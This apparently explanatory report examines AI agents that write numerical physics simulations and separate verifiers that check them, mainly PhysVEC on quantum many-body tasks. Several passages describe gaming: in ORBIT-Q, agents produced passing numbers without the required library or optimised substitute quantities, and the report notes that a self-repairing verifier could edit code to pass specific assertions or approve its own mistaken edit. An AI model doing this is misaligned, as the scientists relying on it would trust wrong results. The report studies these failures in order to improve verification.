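# AI physicists that check numerical simulations: separating the author agent from the verifier

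## What does it mean to separate writing a simulation from checking it?

A numerical simulation is a computer program that approximates how a physical system behaves when its equations are too hard to solve by hand. Physicists and engineers use simulations to study magnets, alloys, bridges and stars, and they have begun to have language models write these programs. In some of these AI systems, an author agent writes the simulation and a verifier, which can be a second agent or an ordinary program, tests it. The verifier then accepts, rejects or sometimes repairs the simulation. The alternative is self-checking, in which a single agent writes the code, tests it and decides when to submit it.

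An example from quantum physics shows what needs checking. In *Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to reproduce figures from published physics articles. One figure came from a 1994 article on the two-chain Hubbard model, which describes electrons on two parallel rows of sites. Electrons can hop between neighbouring sites, and the energy is higher when two electrons share a site. The figure plots how strongly the spins at two sites are correlated at half filling, which means one electron per site on average.

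Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest of the four models in the study, wrote a script for this figure under each of two set-ups. Both scripts ran without an error message, but both were wrong. One had the wrong number of electrons, so the system was not at half filling. The other had faulty hopping terms, which made the Hamiltonian (the operator that gives the system's energy) non-Hermitian. A Hermitian operator equals its own conjugate transpose, which guarantees that the energies are real numbers. For hopping, this means that every term moving an electron from site A to site B has a partner that moves it back with the complex-conjugate strength.

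Deng and colleagues could tell that both curves were wrong because the correct one had already been published. A physicist running a new simulation has no published curve to compare against, so Deng and colleagues' system, PhysVEC, adds two verifiers to the author agent.

### Where errors enter

Roy, in *Verification*, an encyclopedia entry, breaks a simulation into steps: choose the equations, choose a way to discretise them, write the code, then run it with particular grids, time steps and tolerances. A metal rod with its ends at zero degrees is enough to show all of them. The heat equation for the rod is

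∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

It relates the speed at which the temperature T changes to how sharply T curves along the rod, and α is the diffusivity of the metal. A computer cannot store a continuous rod, so the programmer picks points a distance Δx apart and moves forward in time steps of length Δt. Differences between neighbouring points take the place of the derivatives:

new Tᵢ = Tᵢ + (α Δt/Δx²)(Tᵢ₊₁ − 2Tᵢ + Tᵢ₋₁)

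This replacement is the discretisation, and the program applies the rule to every point at every step.

Each stage can go wrong separately. The equation may leave out something that matters, such as heat escaping through the sides of the rod. A parameter may be wrong, as when someone enters the diffusivity of copper for a steel rod; the electron count in the Hubbard script was this kind of error. The discretisation always introduces some error. For the scheme above, Roy gives a leading error with terms proportional to Δt and Δx², so halving Δx cuts the spatial part to a quarter.

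Many other schemes produce a large set of simultaneous equations, which a solver works through by repeated approximation. Stopping the solver too early leaves another error. Computers also introduce a small rounding error because they keep only a finite number of digits. The code may contain a wrong sign or index. Even if the simulation runs flawlessly, the scientist can plot the wrong quantity or misread the units. *Grounds for trust* (2019), a philosophical paper on why anyone should believe a simulation, includes human error in analysing the results among the errors that checking a calculation should prevent.

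These errors can also hide one another. Suppose the rod has length 1 and α = 1, and its temperature starts as sin(πx). At time 0.1 the exact temperature at the midpoint is 0.3727. A correct program that uses ten intervals and 25 time steps gives 0.3684, about 1% too low, entirely because of the discretisation. If a bug also makes α 1% too small, the answer becomes 0.3722, and the faulty program looks more accurate than the correct one. Oberkampf and Trucano (2007), in *Verification and Validation Benchmarks*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, warn that programming errors, weak algorithms and numerical inaccuracies may cancel and give "the illusion of an accurate representation" of an experiment.

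*ASCEND* (2026), a system of AI agents for scientific computing, avoids this problem for the two-dimensional heat equation by starting from a temperature pattern for which both the original equation and its discretised version have exact answers. For the rod, the exact discretised answer is 0.3684. A correct program must match that number to within rounding, so the program that gives 0.3722 fails. The difference between 0.3684 and 0.3727, the exact answer to the original equation, is the discretisation error alone.

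### Verification and validation

Computational scientists distinguish verification from validation, though the two words are nearly synonyms in ordinary speech. Verification establishes that a program solves the chosen equations correctly and accurately enough. Validation establishes how well those equations describe the real world, which normally takes experimental data. *Astrophysical Validation* (2018) credits Boehm and Blottner with describing verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations".

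Verification has two parts. Code verification means looking for mistakes in the program and its algorithms, mostly by running the program on problems with known answers. Solution verification means estimating the numerical error in one run, for instance by repeating the run on a finer grid. A program can pass code verification and still give inaccurate results if the user picks a grid that is too coarse. For example, the heat program contains no mistakes, but its result is 1% off with ten intervals.

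The agents in PhysVEC and similar systems mostly do verification, of both kinds. The term "physical validity" can obscure this. Deng and colleagues use it to mean that a script sets up the intended physical system and solves it reliably, and they judge success by comparison with a published calculation. None of their tests would show whether the two-chain Hubbard model is a good description of any real material.

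The wrong electron number is hard to classify, because the software library may be free of bugs and the numerics may have converged even though the script describes a different system. It still counts as a verification failure under the definition that the American aeronautics and mechanical engineering societies adopted. That definition, quoted by Oberkampf and Trucano, requires the implementation to accurately represent "the developer's conceptual description of the model". For an AI agent, that description is a scientific article or a written request, and the agent can misread either.

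### When there is no answer to compare with

Testing ordinary software is simple in principle. The tester runs the program on an input whose correct output is known and checks whether the program produces that output. Testers call the source of the expected output an oracle. A program that sorts lists can be tested on any short list, because a person can sort the list by hand.

Scientists usually run a simulation because nobody knows the answer, so the most important runs have no known correct result to check against. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. In the literature review *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), 30% of the primary studies reported it as a difficulty. *Challenges for Verifying and Validating Scientific Software in Computational Materials Science* (2019) states that for codes that explore new ideas and methods, nobody knows the expected result or can predict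 it beforehand. Oberkampf and Trucano write that even for code verification, the correct answer is available in only a relatively small number of isolated cases.

Scientists use substitutes. The 2018 review lists exact solutions, measurements, simplified data, professional judgement and "pseudo oracles", which are typically second programs written to do the same job. All are partial. Exact solutions tend to exist for simple geometries and weak interactions, and a second program may contain the same mistake as the original. For AI systems, Deng and colleagues object to two common substitutes. Answers prepared by experts take a great deal of work and are often impractical for real research tasks. Using a language model as a judge takes less work, but the model is prone to the same hallucinations it is supposed to detect.

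Still, a tester can often recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. DevelopSense, a software-testing blog, credits this point to the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker and illustrates it with the cosine function. An output of 4.2 must be wrong, whatever the input, because cosines lie between −1 and 1. Both Hubbard scripts would fail such a check. A verifier can count the electrons and the sites, or compare the Hamiltonian with its conjugate transpose, without knowing what the spin correlations should be. But these checks miss wrong answers within the plausible range, such as a temperature of 0.3722.

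An oracle can also be faulty, and testing it only on a correct program won't show whether it misses defects. ASCEND tested its oracle by planting ten realistic defects, along with three harmless changes that it should accept. The oracle detected only six defects at first. Three of the four apparent misses were mistakes in the planting procedure. In the fourth, a real miss, a run had silently dropped from double to single precision, and the oracle had relaxed its tolerance to match instead of holding the run to the precision the task required. After the repairs, it rejected all ten defects and accepted all three harmless changes.

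### The write, run, repair loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program executes the commands it writes and feeds the results back into its input. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave this loop the form that, according to Deng and colleagues, most agents for scientific simulation still follow. The agent thinks, acts, observes the result and repeats. At each step, it chooses its next action based on its context, which contains everything it has observed and done so far. *ReAct* added a kind of action called a "thought", a passage of reasoning that changes nothing in the outside world but joins the context and so influences later steps.

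Yao and colleagues tested the value of these observations on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. When the model reasoned without looking anything up, hallucinated facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures they examined by hand. When it could search Wikipedia, hallucination accounted for none. The searches helped with errors that an encyclopedia can expose, but overall accuracy did not improve (27.4% with searches, 29.4% without). Faulty reasoning now made up 47% of the failures, and searches that returned nothing useful made up another 23%.

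In programming, the observation is whatever the computer prints. In Deng and colleagues' plain version of the loop, which they also call ReAct, the agent reads the article, writes a script and runs it. It then reads the error message, edits the code and runs it again, for up to eight rounds. A second version, ReAct-RAG, also lets the agent consult the software libraries' manuals. They scored both versions on executability, the share of scripts that run without an error, whether or not the physics is right. The share generally stayed below 50% for the plain loop and rarely exceeded 75% with the manuals. The four models tested (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Max and Claude Sonnet 4) are no longer the strongest available, so these percentages probably understate what current agents can do.

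Once a script runs without errors, extra rounds give the agent no new evidence, so where the loop stops has little to do with the strength of the model. A script triggers an error message if it calls a function that does not exist or combines arrays of incompatible shapes, but not if it puts 18 electrons on 20 sites, because 18 and 20 are both valid inputs. Manuals do not help with this. They explain how to set the number of electrons in a given library, but the number itself has to come from the article. In the two-chain Hubbard task, the plain loop produced the non-Hermitian Hamiltonian and the loop with manuals produced the wrong electron count.

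An agent can also write its own physics tests, and newer agents do. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied such self-checking in finite element analysis, a method that divides a solid into small pieces to compute how it deforms. Their agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5, and could execute and revise their code before submitting it. The study still collected 249 runs in which an agent completed its work and submitted an incorrect program. A testing step alone is therefore not enough, and it may also matter who writes the tests and what that tester has already seen.

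### Earlier forms of separate checking

Engineers had developed a similar suspicion about themselves decades earlier. In January 1992 the National Research Council convened a committee to review how NASA developed and verified the Space Shuttle's flight software. In its report, *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), the committee complained that industry had numerous definitions of "independent verification and validation" and that NASA had coined further terms of its own. The core idea is that people other than the developers examine the software. NASA set up a dedicated programme for this in 1993, and attributes the decision to recommendations from the Council and from the presidential commission on the Challenger accident. A later audit notice carried by SpaceNews describes the programme's facility in West Virginia as a "technically independent organization"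 that helps to keep the checks unbiased. In a related practice, N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately so that the outputs can be checked against one another.

*AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended this separation to language models. The system has a programmer agent, a test designer agent and an ordinary Python script that runs the tests. The test designer writes the tests from the task description without seeing the code. The script runs the code against the tests and returns any failures to the programmer, which revises the code.

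The comparison was with a single agent that wrote the code and then the tests in one conversation. Both setups used GPT-3.5 on two collections of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. A test counted as accurate if the exercise's official solution passed it.

| | One agent | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate tests, HumanEval | 61.0% | 87.8% |
| Accurate tests, MBPP | 51.8% | 89.9% |
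| Correct programs, HumanEval | 71.3% | 79.9% |
| Correct programs, MBPP | 79.4% | 89.9% |

Huang and colleagues suggest two explanations. Doing both jobs may distract the agent, and tests written after the code may miss the same cases the code does. If the code ignores an empty list, for example, the tests are likely to ignore it too. Besides the separation, they credit the careful prompt they gave the test designer. Running the tests also mattered a great deal. On HumanEval, the programmer alone solved 61.0% of the exercises. It solved 64.0% when it could read the designer's tests but not run them, and the full system solved 79.9%.

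There is little basis for expecting the same gain in physics, because a test designer can work out by hand what a short exercise should return, but not the spin correlations of a Hubbard model. The accuracy figures also measure only how often a test would reject a correct program (a false alarm), not how often it would pass a wrong one (a false acceptance), so a test that accepts any number would score 100%. AgentCoder's programmer and test designer are less independent than NASA's reviewers, who are different people in a different organisation. Both are the same language model with different instructions, so the model may well misunderstand a task in the same way in both roles.

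For simulations, then, the evidence has to show how many of the author agent's errors a separate verifier catches, which errors it misses and why, and how often it makes the same physics mistake as the author agent and so confirms a wrong result.

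## How does PhysVEC divide the work between an author and two verifiers?

PhysVEC passes each task through three agents in a fixed order. An author agent reads a physics article and writes a script to reproduce one of its figures. A programming verifier gets the script to run without errors. A scientific verifier then tests whether the script simulates the right system and whether its numerical settings are fine enough. Both verifiers repair the faults they find, whereas in AgentCoder only the programmer agent can change the code.

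Deng and colleagues label each result with the name of one language model, which apparently serves as the author and both verifiers. The agents therefore differ in their instructions, their tools and what they can read.

### The benchmark

Deng and colleagues built their own test collection, QMP-Bench, from 21 published articles on quantum many-body physics, the study of systems in which many quantum particles interact. It has 100 tasks of four kinds.

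| Method | What it does | Software | Tasks | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor networks | Stores a quantum state as a set of small linked arrays | ITensors | 36 | 9 |
| Neural-network states | Trains a neural network to represent a quantum state | NetKet | 18 | 4 |
| Quantum circuits | Imitates a quantum computer on an ordinary one | Qiskit | 20 | 3 |
| Density-functional theory | Computes the properties of molecules from their electron density | ORCA | 26 | 5 |

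Each task consists of the article's LaTeX source and a short request that names a figure. If the figure covers many parameter values, the request includes only a few of them. The agent has to find the model, parameters and method in the article, because nobody simplifies the physics for it beforehand.

QMP-Bench draws one to nine tasks from each article. Tasks from the same article often share a model and much of the code, so the benchmark amounts to fewer than 100 independent trials.

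Such work was hard for agents in early 2026. *PRBench* (2026), a similar collection that Deng and colleagues cite, has 30 tasks from 11 subfields of physics. The best system scored 34% overall, and no system reproduced any task from start to finish.

### The author agent

One QMP-Bench task comes from Tezuka and Ueda's 2008 article on trapped Fermi gases. The system is a row of 200 sites with 20 spin-up and 20 spin-down particles. Particles of opposite spin attract each other when they share a site, and a harmonic trap pulls all the particles towards the middle. The task is to find the density of each kind of particle along the row.

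The author agent starts with a free-form plan that lists the model, the article's parameters and the calculation steps. It then searches a local collection of software manuals and summarizes what it finds. Finally, it writes the script from the plan and the summary.

The script must follow a set layout in which each small job has its own "element function". In the trap script, separate functions define the sites, build the Hamiltonian, prepare a starting state, run the solver and measure the densities. A "run" function calls these in order, and a "main" function holds the parameters from the article.

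Deng and colleagues use a formula to show why long scripts are fragile. If each function has a probability p of containing no programming error, and errors in different functions are independent, then a script with N functions is free of errors with probability pᴺ. For p = 0.9 and N = 8, this is 0.43, so more than half of such scripts contain an error. Raising p to 0.99 would raise the probability of an error-free script to 0.92.

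Real errors are unlikely to be independent. An agent that misremembers a library's naming rules will probably repeat the mistake in several functions. This clustering leaves more scripts without errors than the formula predicts, but gives the faulty ones several errors each. The plain write-run-repair loop fixes those scripts slowly, because a program usually stops at its first error and the agent finds only one per round. If the functions are separate, a verifier can test all of them in the same round.

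### The programming verifier

The programming verifier receives the script and first runs a unit test on each element function. A function that builds a Hamiltonian cannot run alone because it needs sites to act on, so the verifier runs it together with background functions that already work, including a solver. If the program crashes, the fault is most likely in the function under test.

Another agent prepares the background functions in advance. It reads the official manuals and code repositories, writes reusable functions and revises them until they run. They are "known good" only in the sense that they run, so they can still be wrong for a particular physical system.

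The unit tests produce a report that marks each function as correct or wrong and describes any error. In Deng and colleagues' example for the trap task, the solver function passed, but the function that measures densities failed because it called a library routine in a way the library does not accept. Unit tests normally also compare a function's output with an expected value, but PhysVEC's look for programming errors, so a Hamiltonian with a wrong sign could pass.

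The verifier runs integration tests to find functions that work separately but fail together. In these tests, it rebuilds the "run" function one step at a time. The first version only creates the sites, the second adds the starting state, and later versions add the rest. The verifier runs these versions in parallel, and the simplest version that fails shows which step introduces the conflict.

The trap script failed at the second level, with only one of its eight functions working. One function created sites of ITensors' "Fermion" type, which ignores spin and allows at most one particle per site. Another set up the starting state using labels that this type does not recognise. Both had passed their unit tests, probably because the background code supplied "Electron" sites, which can hold one spin-up and one spin-down particle.

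The 26 density-functional tasks get no integration tests, because ORCA does not accept incomplete input files. For the other tasks, the verifier combines both kinds of report into a list of repairs. It looks up each error in the manuals, edits the script and tests it again, for up to eight rounds. If it succeeds, it passes on a script that runs to the end.

### The scientific verifier

The scientific verifier receives the running script together with a rubric and a set of physical assertions. Human experts write both for each task.

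The rubric is a four-part checklist covering what the script should reproduce, the physical system, the method and the parameters. For the trap task, it requires hopping between all neighbouring sites, a hopping strength of 1 and a numerical cutoff no larger than 10⁻⁷. The rubric also lists the density-matrix renormalisation group (DMRG) as the method. DMRG stores the quantum state as a chain of arrays and sweeps back and forth along it, adjusting the arrays to lower the energy.

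The verifier reads the code and marks each item as satisfied or not. It repeats this several times at a rising "temperature", a setting that controls how varied a language model's output is. Deng and colleagues find that this reduces misjudgements. The verifier must check what the code does, because the comments can mislead. In the printed trap script, the comments describe the lattice as "scaled down from 200" sites, but the code still uses 200.

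Physical assertions require the verifier to run the code. One assertion for the trap task reduces the system to two sites with one spin-up and one spin-down particle, no interaction and no trap. With a hopping strength of 1, a single particle on two sites has energy levels at −1 and +1. Particles of opposite spin can both occupy the lower level, so the lowest total energy is −2. The verifier rewrites "main" with these settings, calls the script's functions and accepts an answer within 5% of −2. Other assertions use symmetries or parameter values with known exact results.

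This procedure tests the functions but not the article's settings, which the verifier has replaced. For example, an assertion that sets the trap depth to zero cannot detect a wrong depth. The rewritten "main" also prints only the energy, so the assertion does not test the code that measures and plots the density. The rubric has to check both the settings and the density code.

If the script fails either test, the verifier edits it and starts the tests again, until the script passes both or the verifier reaches the limit on rounds. Once the script passes, the verifier checks convergence by increasing a setting that controls accuracy, such as the number of DMRG sweeps, until the result changes by less than a fixed amount. It then outputs the reproduced figure.

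### The trap task from start to finish

Deng and colleagues describe a complete run of the trap task with Qwen3-Max. The rubric test showed that the script defined the trap depth incorrectly and did not rescale the density as the article does. The verifier adapted the script to six assertions, and the script passed all six.

A wrong trap depth can badly distort a simulation's results. In the printed script, the article's depth of 0.16 is the height of the potential at the ends of the row, so the code has to convert it into a strength per squared site, 4 × 0.16/200², or 0.000016. Using 0.16 directly would make the trap 10,000 times too steep. The plain ReAct script for this task did have a wrong depth, which squeezed the particles into a small region. ReAct with manuals produced a density that had large oscillations and was not centred in the trap. Deng and colleagues attribute this to a calculation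 that had not converged.

To test convergence, the scientific verifier raised the number of sweeps from 40 to 80 and tracked the ground-state energy. It judged that the calculation had converged, and the final figure was almost identical to the published one.

The energy was convenient to monitor, but the figure shows densities, which can still be changing after the energy has converged. Near the ground state, a small error in the quantum state changes the energy only to second order but can change the densities to first order. Comparing the density curves at 40 and 80 sweeps would have tested convergence more directly, though the match with the published figure suggests that the densities had converged too.

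### What the comparisons measured

Deng and colleagues evaluated executability on all 100 tasks. PhysVEC substantially outperformed both ReAct versions for every model and every kind of task. Its repairs also improved executability over the author agent's first draft.

The comparison allowed every system eight rounds, but a PhysVEC round involves much more work. For a script with eight functions, the programming verifier can run eight unit tests and eight integration levels before making a repair, while the plain loop runs the script once. In the programming stage, PhysVEC typically used less than 1 million input tokens (words or parts of words) and less than 0.3 million output tokens per task. This cost a few dollars on average, substantially more than the baselines. There was no comparison at equal cost, so some of PhysVEC's advantage may come from extra computation.

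There is much less evidence on physical validity. Deng and colleagues ran the scientific verifier on only five tasks, citing limits on computation. Quantum many-body simulations are computationally demanding, and a convergence test repeats them at higher accuracy. The language model was probably not the main computational load, as this stage mostly used less than 0.5 million input and 0.5 million output tokens per task.

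PhysVEC completed substantially more of the five tasks than either ReAct version, and Qwen3-Max completed the most of the four models. But each task is worth 20 percentage points, and a system with a true success rate of 55% would still complete all five about one time in twenty. Five tasks are too few to rank the models or to estimate how often PhysVEC would succeed on the other 95.

Deng and colleagues also report that the number of completed tasks grew with further rounds of scientific testing. They plot a cumulative count, which cannot fall, so only the size of the increase is informative. With five tasks per model, the count can rise by at most five.

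A larger problem is that PhysVEC had a rubric and assertions from human experts, and the baselines had neither. The trap rubric specifies the hopping strength, the method and the coordinate for the horizontal axis. An ordinary ReAct agent with the same rubric might have corrected its own trap depth. The experiment therefore supports the claim that expert criteria, together with an agent that applies them, improve the physics, but it cannot show how much of the improvement comes from having a separate agent do the checking. Measuring that would require a comparison with a single agent that has the same model, criteria and budget.

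It is also unclear how well the criteria were kept from the author agent. Besides the request, the task file that starts the pipeline contains the name of the rubric file and a list of the limiting cases. If the surrounding program passes these fields on, the author agent can see some of the tests before it writes the script. That might produce better scripts, but passing those tests would be weaker evidence that a script is right.

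### Does each test add new information?

Deng and colleagues give a theoretical reason why several tests should be effective. They start with a set of candidate scripts, 𝓗, and define the initial uncertainty as H₀ = log |𝓗|, the logarithm of the number of candidates. If test i contributes information Iᵢ, the remaining uncertainty is

H_final = H₀ − Σ Iᵢ

The number of candidates that survive all the tests is then proportional to exp(−Σ Iᵢ), so test i cuts the number by a factor of exp(Iᵢ).

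The formula can fail because tests overlap. Suppose there are 1,024 candidate scripts and each of two tests would reject half of them. If the second test rejects half of the scripts that survived the first, 256 remain, as the formula predicts. But if both tests reject the same 512 scripts, the second adds nothing and 512 remain. The sum is correct only if each Iᵢ measures what a test adds to the tests before it.

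Some of PhysVEC's tests overlap, while others catch different faults. A script with no hopping fails the rubric item on neighbouring sites, and it also fails the two-site assertion because its energy would be 0 instead of −2. The assertion is therefore redundant for this fault. However, a rubric item can detect a wrong trap depth, which the two-site assertion cannot.

Counting candidates also treats every script as equally likely, but language models make some mistakes far more often than others. A set of tests could reject 99% of all possible scripts and still miss the one error a model usually makes. The formula also assumes that the test results are correct, but a language model judges each rubric item and can make mistakes.

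The formula describes a filter that only removes candidates, but PhysVEC edits a script that fails and tests the new version. This makes PhysVEC more likely to end up with a working script, but also gives a faulty script more chances to pass.

### A verifier that repairs what it checks

In PhysVEC, the verifier that diagnoses a fault also edits the code and then judges whether the edit worked. Rewriting a function makes the verifier a developer of the code it checks, unlike NASA's independent reviewers, who did not develop the software they reviewed.

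It is practical for the agent that ran the tests to repair the script, because it already has the error messages and failed results. If it had to describe them to the author agent instead, some detail might get lost. PhysVEC also tests the script again after each repair, which is much safer than accepting an edit untested.

The protection from the second test depends on who supplied the answer. In the two-site assertion, a person wrote down −2, and a misguided edit will not change that number. A rubric item usually leaves more room for interpretation. For example, a verifier that misunderstands half filling, the condition that a script in the two-chain Hubbard task violated, might change a correct electron number to a wrong one. The same misunderstanding could then lead it to mark the item as satisfied when it checks its own edit.

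Assertions can also miss faults, because the verifier runs a version of the script that it wrote itself. If it corrects a faulty function while adapting the code to two sites, the adapted version passes and the original keeps the fault. Deng and colleagues report that the adaptations in the trap task were faithful. A program could enforce faithful adaptation by replacing only the parameters and locking the element functions.

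The programming verifier poses a different risk, because its goal is to make the script run. The correct way to repair the mismatch between "Fermion" sites and the starting state is to switch to "Electron" sites. An agent could instead keep the spinless "Fermion" sites and change the starting state to match. The Hamiltonian would then cause further errors, since it refers to spin-up and spin-down particles. If the agent kept removing whatever caused an error, it could end up with a script that runs but simulates particles without spin.

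The two-site assertion would catch this. Two identical spinless particles cannot share the lower energy level, so they fill the levels at −1 and +1, and the total energy is 0. This is a good reason to run the scientific verifier after the programming verifier. But Deng and colleagues did so for only five tasks, so their results for all 100 tasks do not show whether repairs that made scripts run also introduced physics errors.

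During repeated repair, an agent that sees which assertions failed can also edit the script until it passes those particular cases without fixing the underlying fault. One safeguard would be to hold back some assertions until the repairs are finished. The published figures served this purpose in the five-task experiment, because the final score depended on a comparison with them.

That score counts completed tasks. A task can remain incomplete because the verifier keeps rejecting the script until the rounds run out, or because it accepts a wrong one. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that current models sometimes fail to correct an error after several rounds, such as a subtle inaccuracy in a Hamiltonian. If the tests are still failing at that point, the user at least has a warning, which a false acceptance doesn't give. False acceptance is also the outcome that matters most when the verifier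 judges its own edits. To measure it, researchers would need to count how many accepted scripts were wrong, ideally both with and without allowing the verifier to edit.

Later systems have separated the two jobs more strictly. *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Residual Agents, a system with a planner, executors and a critic. The critic compares each intermediate result with the article. If a result fails, the executors repair the step or the planner changes the plan. All three roles use the same language model, but the critic does not judge its own code.

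Du and colleagues tested this system on 59 tasks from computational quantum science. The critic rejected more than half of the intermediate results, and 90% of the successful tasks needed at least one correction. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the system solved about 85% of the tasks, compared with 68% for DeepSeek's ordinary agent software. It solved 13 tasks that the ordinary software had not, but the net gain was about ten, so it must have failed about three that the ordinary software solved.

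Some of this gain may not come from the critic. Residual Agents also uses a memory of lessons from earlier failures, and a human expert reviews every addition to it. Du and colleagues developed that memory on the five hardest of the 59 tasks.

*ORBIT-Q* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) goes further and leaves all checking until the agent has finished. Its benchmark has 12 quantum-programming tasks. A program first tests the numerical output, and then GPT-5.5 examines the source code. A human expert decides ambiguous cases, and no stage repairs the code.

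The numerical test alone often accepted invalid work. Some agents produced acceptable numbers without using the required software library. Others optimised a substitute for the physical quantity or left out required steps. On the library that gave the best results, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) with GPT-5.5 passed 10 of the 12 tasks, the highest score. But GPT-5.5 also led the code review, so a verifier that never edits can still share a model with the author.

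### Newer models and the published record

The four models in the PhysVEC study date from 2025. Du and colleagues found that Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, reproduced about 93% of their 59 tasks with the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. This figure is not comparable with the PhysVEC results, because the articles and scoring differ from those of QMP-Bench and experts had already corrected errors in the source material. Still, it makes it doubtful that PhysVEC would improve on a current agent as much as it improved on the ReAct loops.

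No independent group appears to have tested this by rerunning PhysVEC. Du and colleagues cite PhysVEC but don't include it in their comparison. Its developers revised their article in May 2026, renaming the benchmark from QMB100 to QMP-Bench. They also wrote a separate paper on the benchmark, *QMP-Bench* (Deng, Wang and colleagues), whose abstract again reports that verification significantly improves performance.

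A replication would also have to check the published figures. Du and colleagues started with 60 articles and found inconsistencies between the text, the code and the results in 18 of them. Experts could resolve 17 of these cases, sometimes by consulting the released code. In the remaining one, a figure was supposed to show the variance of a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1. Such a variance cannot exceed 0.25, but the figure showed a value of 0.49. The released code had computed the variance of a different quantity, and rerunning that code did not reproduce the published values.

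Those articles come from a neighbouring field, so they don't show that 30% of the QMP-Bench articles have similar problems. But PhysVEC's score for physical validity depends on agreement with published results. If one of the five were wrong, the comparison would count a correct simulation as a failure and could reward a script that repeated the article's mistake.

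## What can a verifier test when the right answer is unknown?

A new simulation has no published value to compare with, so a verifier has to test special cases or general properties whose outcomes are known. If the script fails such a test, something is wrong, provided the expected outcome and the tolerance are right. A pass is weaker evidence because a wrong mechanism can produce a correct number, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, points out. The usefulness of a test therefore depends on which faults would make a script fail it.

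PhysVEC's trap task is useful for comparing tests because many of its special cases can be solved with simple arithmetic. It has 200 sites, 20 particles of each spin, hopping strength t = 1, interaction U = −4 and trap depth A = 0.16.

### Small cases with exact answers

A quantum system with few sites has few possible states. A computer can list them all, write the Hamiltonian as a matrix and find its lowest eigenvalue. This method is called exact diagonalisation. The full trap task has about 10⁵⁴ states, far too many to list. Two sites with one particle of each spin have only four: both particles on the left, both on the right, and two arrangements with one particle on each site.

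The ground state combines the two paired arrangements equally, and likewise the two separated ones, which reduces the problem to a 2 × 2 matrix. Its diagonal entries are U for the paired states and 0 for the separated states, and its off-diagonal entries are −2t. The lowest eigenvalue is

E = (U − √(U² + 16t²))/2

Deng and colleagues print an assertion with t = 1, U = 0 and A = 0, which gives an energy of −2. They print only this value, and the other energies below were calculated for this report from their example.

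A script that counts each hopping term twice returns −4 and fails. But a script with the wrong sign of U still returns the correct −2, because setting U to zero removes the interaction. That mistake would make the real simulation wrong, since it turns attraction between the particles into repulsion. Running the two-site case at U = −4 reveals the error, because the correct energy is −4.83 and the wrong sign gives −0.83.

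A two-site system is a poor test of the trap. *Density-Matrix Renormalization Group Study of Trapped Imbalanced Fermi Condensates* (Tezuka and Ueda, 2007), the preprint of the article behind the task, defines the trap energy of a particle on site i as V[i − (L − 1)/2]², where L is the number of sites and V = 4A/L². With L = 2, both sites are half a spacing from the centre, so the trap adds V/4 to a particle's energy on either site. For A = 0.16, V is also 0.16, so the trap adds 0.08 for the two particles together, and the correct energy at U = 0 is −1.92. A script that omits the trap returns −2, which is about 4% off and passes a test with PhysVEC's 5% tolerance.

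The two-site case also cannot reveal the mistake that makes the full trap 10,000 times too steep. The factor 4/L² equals 1 when L = 2, so a script that uses the depth A directly as the strength V still gets the right answer. Four sites would be better, because V should then be a quarter of A.

### Limiting cases at full size

A verifier can also keep all 200 sites and simplify the physics by setting U = 0. Particles of opposite spin then do not interact, and particles of the same spin only have to occupy different energy levels. The verifier can write a 200 × 200 matrix for a single particle, find the energy levels and put one particle of each spin in each of the lowest 20. This gives the exact U = 0 density in the real trap in a moment on a laptop.

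The script's DMRG solver should reproduce that density. Unlike the two-site assertion, this test checks the trap, the conversion from depth to strength, and the solver at its working size, but it still cannot detect a wrong U.

A missing trap shows up more clearly in the density than in the total energy. The energy is about −76.8 with the trap and −78.6 without it, a difference of just over 2%, so a script with no trap would again pass a test with a 5% tolerance. With the trap, the density of each spin is about 0.13 particles per site in the middle and falls towards zero at the ends. Without the trap, it is about 0.10 almost everywhere.

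Ocean simulations also have solvable limits, although their full equations have no general solution. *Property Testing for Ocean Models* (Cherian, 2025) collects several. In one, the pressure force on a current exactly balances the Coriolis force, the sideways push from the Earth's rotation, so the current should keep flowing unchanged. A tester can start the model with such a current and check that it stays the same after any number of time steps.

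### Symmetries and conservation laws

A symmetry test needs no solvable limit, so it can run on the full simulation with the interaction switched on. The trap and the row of sites are unchanged when reflected about the middle, so the density on the first site must equal the density on the last, the second must equal the second-to-last, and so on. One of the wrong curves in Deng and colleagues' comparison was not centred in the trap, so a verifier could have rejected it with this test without seeing the published figure. The test cannot detect a wrong trap depth or the wrong sign of the interaction U, because neither error breaks the symmetry.

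The developers of MOM6, an ocean model that Cherian describes, rotate the simulated ocean by 90° and check that the flow rotates with it. This exposes a mistake, such as a swapped index, in the code for only one direction. If the programmer made the same mistake in both directions, the model still passes the test.

Testing a symmetry can reveal a fault that comparison with an exact solution misses. In one of Hamdi and colleagues' experiments, an author agent wrote a program for the stretching of rubber-like solids. Its first version matched an exact solution for uniform deformation to about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. A separate verifier later shifted every point on the solid's boundary by the same amount. Every interior point should have moved by that amount too, but one moved incorrectly. The author agent traced the error to a wrong derivative in the functions that interpolate displacements inside each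 element.

A verifier can use conservation laws to check totals. If the heated rod from the earlier example has insulated ends, all the heat that leaves one point must arrive at another, so the total stays constant. Checking the total catches a program that subtracts heat from one point without adding it to the next, but misses one whose diffusivity α is 1% too small, because the heat moves too slowly but none of it disappears. Cherian notes that conservation can hold only to the precision expected from the numerical method, so even this test needs a tolerance.

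In the trap task, the density of each spin must add up to 20 particles. A verifier can also use this total to check the plot, where the horizontal axis runs from −1 to 1 and the 200 sites are therefore 0.01 apart. If the rescaled density means particles per unit of that axis, the area under the curve must be 20. Without the rescaling, it would be 0.2. PhysVEC needed a rubric item to find that Qwen3-Max's script had left out the rescaling, but checking the area would also have found it.

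### Manufactured solutions

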